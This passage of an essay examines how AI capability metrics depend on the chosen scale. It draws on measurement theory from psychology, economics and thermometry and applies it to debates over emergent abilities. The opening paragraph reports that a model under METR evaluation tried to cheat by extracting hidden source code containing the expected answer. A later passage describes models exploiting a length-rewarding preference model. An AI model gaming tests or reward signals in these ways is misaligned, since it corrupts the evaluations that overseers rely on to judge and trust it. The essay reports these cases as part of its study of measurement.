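The newest models have become harder to measure for other reasons. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described measurement as getting harder.

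One LessWrong commenter asked whether any relevant measure had failed to improve, and thought that if none had, the exact shape of the curve would usually matter little. Another replied that AI writing had improved on measures such as grammar and vocabulary without getting better as writing. Lewis prefers narrower questions and economic measures such as revenue, which have a unit that people care about. A commenter agreed that revenue was a good measure, and noted that if its current trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

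## How other sciences treat findings that depend on the scale

Psychologists, economists and physicists dealt with findings that depend on the scale long before the problem came up for language models. They have worked out which findings still hold when the scale changes and, in a few cases, how to turn a ranking into a scale with equal units.

### What each kind of scale permits

Stevens classified scales by the changes you can make to all their numbers without making them less useful. Each row of the table allows fewer changes than the row above it, so it supports more statistics.

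| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | Statistics that become usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one exchange of numbers | Number of cases, most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing function | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant | Mean, standard deviation |
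| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

Under Stevens's test, a statistic must stay valid under every permitted change of scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length, which can be recorded equally well in inches or centimetres. Similarly, a statement has empirical content only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails this test because it is true of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50 degrees.

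Comparisons of means fail the test on an ordinal scale. Suppose three people in one group score 1, 3 and 8, and three in another score 2, 4 and 5. The first group has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.7. If we take the square root of each score, the second group has the higher mean, 1.88 against 1.85. The second group has the higher median before and after the change.

### Interactions that a logarithm removes

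Psychologists often look for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which recall falls further in one condition than in another. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, but the natural conclusion, that people forget faster in that condition, is about the information in memory. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate the two. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

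Reaction times show the same thing with simple numbers. Suppose young and old people have to recognise words that are either clear or blurred:

| Scale | Young: clear, blurred | Old: clear, blurred | Effect of blurring on the young | Effect on the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | 400, 500 | 800, 1,000 | +100 | +200 |
| Natural logarithm of milliseconds | 5.99, 6.21 | 6.68, 6.91 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
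| Responses per second | 2.5, 2.0 | 1.25, 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Blurring slows old people twice as much as young people in milliseconds, equally in logarithms and half as much in responses per second.

Suppose early risers take 420 milliseconds in the morning and 520 in the evening, while night owls take 500 in the morning and 450 in the evening. The early risers slow down and the night owls speed up. An increasing function preserves both directions, so it can never make the two changes equal. Loftus's general rule is that only crossing interactions like this one remain after any increasing function is applied. Researchers have to plot the results twice, once with each factor on the horizontal axis, because the lines may cross in only one of the plots.

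Whether a change of scale can remove an interaction can be checked by comparing three numbers: the difference between the groups' averages, the difference between the conditions' averages, and half the difference between the two groups' changes. For the blurred words these are 450, 150 and 50 milliseconds. The interaction is the smallest, so a change of scale can remove it. For the early risers and night owls they are 5, 25 and 75, so no change of scale can remove the interaction, but one can reverse the difference of 5 between the groups. Early risers are slightly faster on average in milliseconds, but slightly slower if every time is raised to the fourth power. *Buy three but get only two*, a follow-up to Loftus, takes its title from the result that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable.

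Claims that an ability jumped also compare two gains, so the same caution applies to them.

Some findings hold even when researchers know only the general shape of the curve. Suppose they know only that recall rises more and more slowly as the information in memory grows. A gain of 20 percentage points near the top then takes more information than the same gain near the bottom. If one group gains 30 points near the top and another gains 10 near the bottom, the first has gained more information, whatever the exact curve. If the larger gain is near the bottom, researchers can't tell which group gained more information without knowing more about the curve.

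### How often published findings depend on the scale

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, checked all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. They found 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only 4 crossed, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline cases in which the lines touched because one factor seemed to have no effect under one of the conditions. The team had to classify nearly half of the interactions by eye because the articles left out the necessary tests.

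A borderline interaction is safe from a change of scale only if the two values are exactly equal. A test that finds no difference doesn't establish that they are equal, especially when a task is so easy or so hard that everyone scores about the same. The same problem arises with a measured floor in a language model's scores.

None of the articles cited Loftus, and none of 14 popular undergraduate statistics textbooks explained the problem. When Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, a plot with a removable interaction, four recognised it as removable.

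A common answer is to choose the scale from a theory of the process. In the diffusion model of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the drift rate measures the quality of that evidence. With the settings that Wagenmakers and colleagues use, a fall in drift rate from 0.70 to 0.47 slows responses from 400 to 450 milliseconds. A fall from 0.21 to 0.16, about a fifth as large, slows them from 600 to 650. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer drift rate to milliseconds for questions about the quality of evidence.

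Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, because drift rate may depend non-linearly on the firing of neurons, which may in turn depend non-linearly on chemistry. Each level has its own legitimate scale. They advise researchers to say which level they mean, because a finding that holds for drift rates may not hold for firing rates.

Researchers can avoid choosing a scale by matching the groups' starting points. To compare forgetting in young and old people, they can first find how long each person must study to recall half of a list after an hour, so that both groups start at 50 per cent. If the young recall 30 per cent a week later and the old 20 per cent, the old have lost more on every scale that increases with recall. Where matching is impractical, researchers can try several plausible scales and see whether the pattern persists.

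### Test scores and happiness

In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang brought the problem into policy debates with a study of the gap in test scores between black and white American children in the first years of school. They showed that order-preserving changes to the scale could overturn conclusions about how the gap grows. For example, if two groups go from averages of 20 and 30 points to 50 and 65, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, but the ratio of the higher average to the lower falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

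Their argument about happiness is more surprising. Surveys commonly ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers practically never show which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang's 2016 draft has this example:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
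| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. To calculate averages, economists usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that everyone switches from one answer to the next at the same levels of happiness. If those levels are 0 and 1, group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68.

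But happiness has no natural unit, so we can replace each value h with any increasing function of it. Bond and Lang use functions such as −e^(−2h), which stretches the lower end of the scale, so that moving from −1 to 0 counts for 6.4 units and moving from 0 to 1 for only 0.9. The averages become −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so A is now happier on average. This is because B's wider curve has more people far below zero, about 1.0 per cent below −1 compared with 0.6 per cent for A, and the new scale gives them great weight.

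A function of this kind, or its mirror image, can reverse the order whenever the two standard deviations differ. The standard deviations estimated from real surveys are never exactly equal, so Bond and Lang conclude that every such ranking depends on the scale.

Bond and Lang's 2018 appendix tests how nine well-known findings about happiness change when the happiness scale is stretched. If happiness is assumed to follow bell curves, a percentage point of unemployment reduces a country's average happiness 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation. With a mild stretch of the upper end of the scale, the two reduce average happiness equally. With a stretch that makes happiness about as unequal as American wealth, unemployment appears to increase average happiness. Similarly strong stretches move Nigeria from first place to last among 59 countries, although Mexico and Uzbekistan stay in the top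 ten throughout.

Bond and Lang consider tying the scale to an outcome, such as the risk of suicide. This would give its units a meaning, but they point out that another outcome might produce a different scale, and that researchers could study the outcome directly instead.

### Replies to the happiness critique

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, distinguish reversals that come from giving the survey answers different numbers from reversals that come from assumptions about people who gave the same answer. In the example above, group B has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, so its average is higher with any increasing set of numbers for the three answers. Bond and Lang's reversal is of the second kind, because it depends on the tails of the fitted curves, which the survey didn't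 measure. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative.

Renumbering survey answers can reverse a finding only if a factor moves people in opposite directions at different points on the scale. This happens in American data on the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness does not rise in the long run as a country gets richer. From 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as national income per person rose. If the answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly. For it to rise, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" must be more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even if the second step is set to zero, the rise is not statistically significant.

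Kaiser and Vendrik argue that most reversals require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, while experiments suggest that people use it roughly linearly, though less so when there are only three answers. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the factors they studied. They set aside the possibility that different people use the same words differently. Bond and Lang tested for this where they had enough answer categories, assuming bell curves or stretched versions of them, and found that people did use the words differently.

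Another reply is to change the statistic. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) uses median regression, and by Stevens's rule, applying any increasing function to the scale does not change the order of two medians. However, a median describes the person in the middle and does not reflect how unhappy the unhappiest people are.

The largest test so far supports part of each side. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reanalyses over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers and finds that the direction and statistical significance of effects mostly survive increasing transformations of the answers, but their relative sizes often do not. The claim that unemployment makes people unhappy is therefore better supported than the claim that it does so 1.7 times as much as inflation. The paper's new experiments again suggest only mild departures from linearity, though they cover a single type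 of well-being scale. The paper recommends that researchers routinely report whether their results survive increasing transformations.

### How thermometers got equal degrees

Temperature began as an ordinal quantity too. A liquid in a glass tube rises as it gets hotter, which is enough to show which of two rooms is hotter. To get degrees, instrument makers marked the liquid's level at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between the marks into equal parts.

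Equal lengths of a thermometer's tube stand for equal differences in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. To check this for mercury, one would have to know the true temperature at several points, which would require a thermometer already known to be right. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs how scientists got out of this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

A thermometer's reading depends on the liquid inside it. A thermometer filled with water and marked in the same way would read about 28 where a mercury thermometer reads 50, if we ignore the expansion of the glass. It would also rank temperatures near freezing incorrectly, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees.

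In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid gave correct thermometer readings by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to give a mixture at 50 degrees, and mercury came closer to the expected readings than other liquids. But this method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a trusted thermometer.

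In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he could test without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities. This counted against mercury as a standard, but it couldn't prove that air expands evenly, since instruments of the same type can all share the same distortion.

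William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in a way that doesn't rely on any particular substance. His definition uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. The engine can also run backwards.

1. Between the same two temperatures, all such engines are equally efficient. If one were better, it could drive another backwards and move heat from cold to hot without any other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.
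2. The ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released therefore depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson defined the ratio of the temperatures to be that ratio of heats.
3. Suppose one engine takes 373 joules from boiling water, does 50 joules of work and passes on 323. A second engine takes in those 323, does another 50 joules of work and releases 273 to freezing water. The temperature between the two engines is then exactly halfway between boiling and freezing.

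Equal steps of temperature now correspond to equal amounts of work in such a chain, whatever the engines are made of. The scale also has a true zero, the temperature at which an engine would release no heat.

No one can build an ideal engine, so the definition still had to be connected to real instruments. The theory implies that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow Thomson's scale. Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a porous plug. Most real gases cool slightly as they pass through, while an ideal gas would not. They could use the measurements to calculate corrections to the air thermometer.

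They used ordinary thermometers for these measurements, so some circularity remained, but it caused little error. If a correction is a tenth of a degree and the thermometer used to find it is wrong by 1 per cent, the error in the correction is about a thousandth of a degree. Scientists used an imperfect standard to develop a theory and then used the theory to improve the standard, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

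In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis raises the possibility that some future theory will give intelligence a non-arbitrary scale, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

### Equal units from order alone

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proposed conjoint measurement, which can produce an interval scale without a physical theory. It needs two factors that affect the same outcome and uses only the order of the outcomes.

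Suppose people recall as many words after studying hard words for 8 minutes as after studying easy words for 5. The same holds for hard words for 13 minutes and easy words for 8, and for hard words for 20 minutes and easy words for 13. Each increase in study time, from 5 to 8, 8 to 13 and 13 to 20 minutes, exactly offsets the same change from easy words to hard ones. If the effects of study time and difficulty add up on some scale, the three increases have equal effects on that scale, and we can number the four study times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius, but the equality of the steps is not. We can establish that equality without assuming that every percentage point of recall represents the same difference in memory.

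All this depends on the effects adding up, which the data can contradict. Loftus gives a made-up example with three levels of each factor, shown here as percentages recalled:

| Words | Short study | Medium study | Long study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Middling | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Hard | 10 | 35 | 55 |

Recall always improves with easier words and with longer study, so no lines cross. Recall is higher for easy words with medium study (70) than for middling words with long study (65). If the effects add up, the change from middling to easy words must therefore have a larger effect than the change from medium to long study. Recall is also higher for middling words with short study (45) than for hard words with medium study (35), so the change from hard to middling words must have a larger effect than the change from short to medium study. Together these imply that recall should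 be higher for easy words with short study than for hard words with long study. It is lower (50 against 55), so no increasing function of recall can make the effects add up.

This test is called double cancellation, and the data would pass it if the figure of 55 were 40. A table with three levels of each factor allows only one such test, while a table with five allows 100, so larger designs can support additivity much more strongly. Random error makes the tests harder to apply to real scores, because two close values may be in the wrong order by chance.

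The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained that his colleagues treat abilities and attitudes as quantities with equal units without testing that assumption. Whether an attribute has such units is an empirical question, and the answer could be no.

In 1946, Stevens gave a practical defence of calculating means from ordinal scores. Strictly speaking, researchers should not do this, but he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose because the practice often leads to fruitful results. That is a good reason to use test scores for prediction, but it doesn't show that their units are equal. Bond and Lang point out that test scores are positively correlated with wages and employment even though they are only ordinal measures of achievement.

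## Tests for telling a principled metric from a cosmetic one

Much of the 2023 forum discussion of the Stanford paper was about which metrics are natural. The sceptic who treated accuracy as the primary metric pointed out that nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to produce jumps, and that the researchers who published the first dozen or so examples mostly hadn't drawn attention to the jumps.

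The defender of partial credit agreed that the older metrics deserve a little priority because they came first. The defender found multiple-choice grade fairly natural and exact match less natural.

### What "natural" can mean

A metric may seem natural only because it is familiar. Americans measure fuel economy in miles per gallon, and most Europeans use litres per 100 kilometres. Drivers in each group find the other unit odd, but that is not evidence that either unit is the better measure.

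The sceptic and the defender both had better reasons than familiarity for preferring their metrics. The sceptic valued accuracy because people had chosen it independently of the results, and because it often matches what they gain or lose in practice. The defender thought a near miss is better than a wild guess, which is true whatever the results are.

We can call a change of metric principled if there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on the shape of the resulting curve, and cosmetic if the shape is the only reason. Several tests help determine whether such a reason exists, though each can mislead.

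### When people chose the metric

Someone who picks a metric after seeing the curve can keep trying metrics until one gives the desired shape. Of the two Stanford replacements, the Brier score left less room for this, because it was decades old and already among BIG-Bench's metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted the other, token edit distance, from an older measure that counts characters, and they applied it after others had reported the arithmetic jumps.

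Using an existing metric isn't a complete safeguard, because there are many to choose from. BIG-Bench had 39 preferred metrics. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of making a given jump look smooth by accident, independently of the others. A researcher who tried them all would then have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

Choosing a metric early also doesn't show that the metric is good. It rules out one kind of bias, but people may have picked the metric because it took little computation.

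Even cross-entropy loss might fail this test if it were applied strictly. The old complaint about perplexity that the sceptics quoted includes an imaginary dialogue in which a forecaster admits that researchers chose a closely related measure, bits per character, from a few thousand metrics after seeing that better values went with better models. The dialogue is satire, but even if it were accurate, it would be a poor reason to distrust the loss today, because researchers have since used the same measure on many models that didn't exist when they chose it. A metric chosen after seeing results can earn trust if people apply it unchanged to new ones.

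### New information and repeated use

One can check whether a new metric adds information by looking for two sets of outputs that get the same score on the old metric but different scores on the new one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an example with two models. One assigns a probability of 0.01 to the correct answer on every test question, and the other assigns 0.45. If some wrong answer is always slightly more probable, both models have an accuracy of zero, but the second has a much lower cross-entropy loss.

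The weakness of this test is that new information can be irrelevant. For example, the number of words in a model's answer separates many answers that tie on exact match, and it might well rise smoothly with model size.

A metric is more credible if it works on many tasks. The forum sceptic complained that the Stanford group used a different metric for each jump it explained away, but the group used only two for its rescored language tasks: edit distance for both arithmetic tasks and the Brier score for the multiple-choice tasks. The number of tasks was the bigger problem. Suppose again that each of 39 metrics has a 5 per cent chance of smoothing any one jump by accident:

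| Number of jumps that one metric must smooth | Chance that at least one of 39 metrics does so by accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 10 | About 4 in a trillion |

With enough tasks, it hardly matters whether the researcher chose the metric in hindsight. Real curves give less protection against such a choice than the table suggests, because results from one model family all come from the same few models. For example, if the largest model had much more training data than the rest, that could affect its results on every task.

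### Predicting models that nobody has tested

One test of a metric is whether it helps to predict how larger models perform, because such a prediction can turn out wrong. The formula that the Apple researchers fitted to twelve benchmarks has passed this test, at least within one training recipe.

But predicting a metric is of little use if the metric measures the wrong thing. The number of arithmetic operations a model performs to produce one token passes all the tests so far, even though it doesn't depend on whether the model gets anything right. Engineers defined it before anyone plotted emergent abilities, it isn't a function of accuracy, one formula covers every task, and anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training begins.

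A metric does not have to be predictable to be principled. Exact match is a sensible way to mark an invoice total even if nobody can forecast when models will get such totals right. Wei holds a smooth surrogate to the stricter standard of predicting the score people want, because prediction is the only reason to use one.

### Mechanisms and consequences

The operation count fails because it is unrelated to success on the task. A metric can be related to success by tracking either the process inside the network that produces the answers or what people gain and lose from those answers.

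For the first kind, Zhilin Zhao lists the evidence that researchers should provide:

1. A simple feature or circuit inside the network predicts the ability.
2. Deleting it removes the ability.
3. Patching, which means copying internal activity from a run that succeeds into one that fails, restores the ability.
4. A reduced mathematical model predicts where the threshold lies.

Deletion experiments support the restricted loss used to study grokking, but no equation predicted when the network would generalise, as one does for the idealised parity network. Zhilin Zhao also warns that mechanisms tend to be specific to a task. Finding that a small network adds with sines and cosines doesn't imply that a language model plans or reasons with an equally tidy circuit.

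The forum complaint about perplexity excludes Elo ratings in Go, because the aim of the game is to win and the rating tracks winning, whereas hardly anyone wants low perplexity for its own sake.

When developers optimise for a metric, they can destroy the correlation with consequences that justified it. Zhilin Zhao gives an example in which people prefer detailed answers because short ones leave out important qualifications. A system trained to predict their preferences may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well on that system may then write longer, less useful answers. Partial credit for nearly correct answers could go wrong in the same way, so a metric that was principled when adopted may need rechecking later.

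### Claims that hold on every permitted scale

If a claim stays true under every permitted change of scale, nobody has to defend the choice of scale. Which changes are permitted depends on the claim. No change is permitted for a claim about the number of sums solved, because that is a count, but for a claim about skill at arithmetic, the score can be replaced with any increasing function of it.

One forum commenter suggested looking for milestones that AI systems reach in a fixed order, such as learning syntax before semantics. Testing this doesn't require a unit of ability, but it does require a cut-off for when an ability counts as present, and the order may depend on that cut-off. For example, ability A might reach 20 per cent before ability B does, while B reaches 80 per cent first. The commenter later thought the order probably also depends heavily on the kind of training data.

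A stronger claim of this kind comes from finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics that Zhilin Zhao proposes for studying emergence. Suppose an ability depends on some condition λ that researchers can vary, and its score rises near a critical value λ_c. Let s be the scale of the model. The proposal is that, for large s,

score = F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν))

F is the same curve at every scale, and the exponent ν determines how quickly the rise narrows as models grow. If ν is 2, a model 100 times larger has a rise one-tenth as wide. Researchers can test the formula by plotting every model's scores against the whole expression in brackets. If it is right, one choice of λ_c and ν puts all the curves on top of each other.

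Applying any increasing function h to the scores turns F into h(F), which is still one curve with the same λ_c and ν. The claim that the rise narrows at this rate therefore holds on every such scale, whereas the steepness of a single curve depends on the scale. Small models would depart from the formula, which Zhilin Zhao presents as a target for research. Proving such exponents for realistic language models is still an open problem.

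Claims that hold on every scale are often too weak for the purpose at hand. For example, a buyer who knows only which of two models is better can't tell whether the better one is worth twice the price.

### When the tests conflict

A metric can do well on one of these tests because of the same property that makes it fail another. The clearest case is mechanism-based measures, which researchers usually derive from a finished network, so they are available only after training and apply to one task. Scoring sums by exact match discards most of the information in a wrong answer, but someone using a sum needs the exact answer. The log-probability of a correct answer follows training compute closely, but it doesn't determine which option a model will choose.

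In the idealised parity network, the weight on the hidden positions has grown tenfold after 90 per cent of the training time, while the error rate is still about 50 per cent. The weight is the right measure for explaining how the network learns or calculating when it will succeed, but it is useless for deciding whether to rely on the network at that point.

No general ranking of the tests resolves such conflicts, because the two people in this example are asking different questions. The same holds for fuel economy. Consider three cars that do 10, 20 and 40 miles per gallon:

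| Miles per gallon | Gallons used over 100 miles | Range on a ten-gallon tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 miles |
| 20 | 5 | 200 miles |
| 40 | 2.5 | 400 miles |

Replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 5 gallons on a 100-mile journey, and replacing that car with one that does 40 saves only 2.5. For crossing a desert without a petrol station, the second replacement is the bigger improvement, because with a 10-gallon tank it adds 200 miles of range instead of 100. Gallons per 100 miles and miles per gallon contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other, but the first is the right unit for comparing fuel used on a fixed journey and the second for comparing range.

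### Triviality depends on the question

Even a function built to straighten a curve isn't trivial in every use. Suppose models in family A with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 10, 30 and 70 per cent. The inverse of this curve converts each score into the size of the family A model that would earn it. Applied to family A's own scores, it just returns the original sizes of 1, 10 and 100 billion.

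Now suppose that models of the same three sizes in family B score 30, 70 and 70 per cent. The same function converts these scores to 10, 100 and 100. Family B's two smaller models therefore match family A models ten times their size, while its largest matches a family A model of equal size. This is a finding about family B, and it could have come out differently. The function is the same in both cases, so whether a metric is trivial depends on the question and the models it is used for, as well as on the function.

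The question a metric answers has to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the curve. Otherwise, anyone could justify a cosmetic metric by inventing a question for it. "How large a family A model would do as well as this one?" passes, because a buyer choosing between the families might ask it. "How much has ability grown, on the scale that makes its growth even?" fails, because its wording already assumes that the growth is even.

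Total loss and the score on a single skill are another pair of metrics that suit different questions. Zhilin Zhao describes a model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, and its loss is the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. With 1,000 equally common skills, learning one of them lowers the loss by a thousandth of its starting value, while the score on that skill's own test goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The loss curve would look almost smooth even though the network learns every skill suddenly. The forum complaint about perplexity includes much the same guess, that the smooth perplexity curve is an average of hundreds or thousands of separate S-curves. If so, the loss is the right measure of overall progress in predicting text, but finding out whether a particular skill is learned suddenly requires a test of that skill.

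### Verdicts on six changes of metric

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to token edit distance | Principled for finding partial progress | It separates wrong answers that exact match treats alike, and it works on any task with one correct string. It is no guide to whether a nearly correct sum is useful. |
| Multiple-choice grade to Brier score | Principled if compared with uniform guessing | It uses probabilities that the grade ignores, but it also improves when a model merely becomes less overconfident. |
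| Accuracy to its own inverse curve | Cosmetic for the family that supplied the curve | The line is straight by construction. On another family it can bend. |
| Squared error to a chosen reconstruction threshold | Cosmetic unless a practical need fixes the threshold | It discards information, and the position of the rise depends on the cut-off. |
| Test accuracy to a mechanism-based measure | Principled for explanation, useless for deciding whether to rely on the network | Deleting the mechanism damages the answers, but the measure can improve long before the answers do. |
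| Time horizon to its logarithm | Principled for growth rates, unproven for capability | Equal steps are equal multiples of human working time. Nobody has shown that they are equal amounts of capability. |

The reconstruction threshold is deliberately cosmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues defined it to show that a metric can create a jump, and plotted results for cut-offs of 0.003 and 0.004. They didn't need an outside reason for either number. The same rule would be principled for a company that scans documents if its customers could read the text only when the error was below 0.003, because the company would then have a reason to choose 0.003 over 0.004.

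Plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic axis adds no information, but it makes a change in the doubling time easier to see, because a constant doubling time gives a straight line. That is a good reason to use the logarithm. It doesn't alter any forecast of the horizon. If a horizon of 10 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours in eight months on either axis. The change of axis is cosmetic when someone chooses it only because the line looks straight.

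### The checklist in *From Approximation to Emergence*

Zhilin Zhao offers a checklist for ruling out other explanations of a reported jump. He advises researchers to replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, score easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts and remove the solved examples from them, and look for internal measures that improve before the jump. He considers a claim of emergence stronger if it passes these checks.

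Two of these checks, on the mix of questions and on the prompt, catch errors that examining the metric would miss. An average over easy and hard questions can stay flat while the scores on both groups change, however well each answer is marked. The prompt matters because solved examples give a model information about the task. Suppose a large model scores 80 per cent with two solved examples and 10 per cent without them, while smaller models score 5 per cent either way. The large model has mainly become better at learning from examples, so it would be wrong to call the jump a new ability at arithmetic. Zhilin Zhao recommends comparing results with several examples, with none, and with instructions only. His definition of an ability includes the series of models, the distribution of questions and the metric, so changing any of them changes the claim.

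The checklist is less strict about smooth curves than about jumps. It uses a continuous score to check exact match but has no check on the continuous score itself, which might be smooth because small models are learning the answer format or becoming less overconfident. A real jump could then wrongly fail the metric check. The tests in this section apply equally to metrics that produce jumps and metrics that remove them.

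Requiring a jump to survive every check would also be too strict for some purposes. A rise in exact match can mark the point at which a model becomes useful for bookkeeping, even if the rise disappears under edit distance. Zhilin Zhao seems to accept this, since he says accuracy is often the right final metric but a poor way to diagnose hidden progress.

Neither set of tests deals with leaked questions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the task and the metric are separate choices, and a good metric can't repair a task whose answers were in the training data. One forum commenter came to suspect that most emergent abilities were cases of such contamination. The commenter cited someone who was surprised that small models scored between 25 and 50 per cent on the first part of the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. That person searched the internet and reported finding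 essentially the same problem as one of the questions on a question-and-answer site, and problems very similar to two others on a mathematics forum. This doesn't prove that the models had learned from those pages, but rescoring their answers couldn't rule it out.
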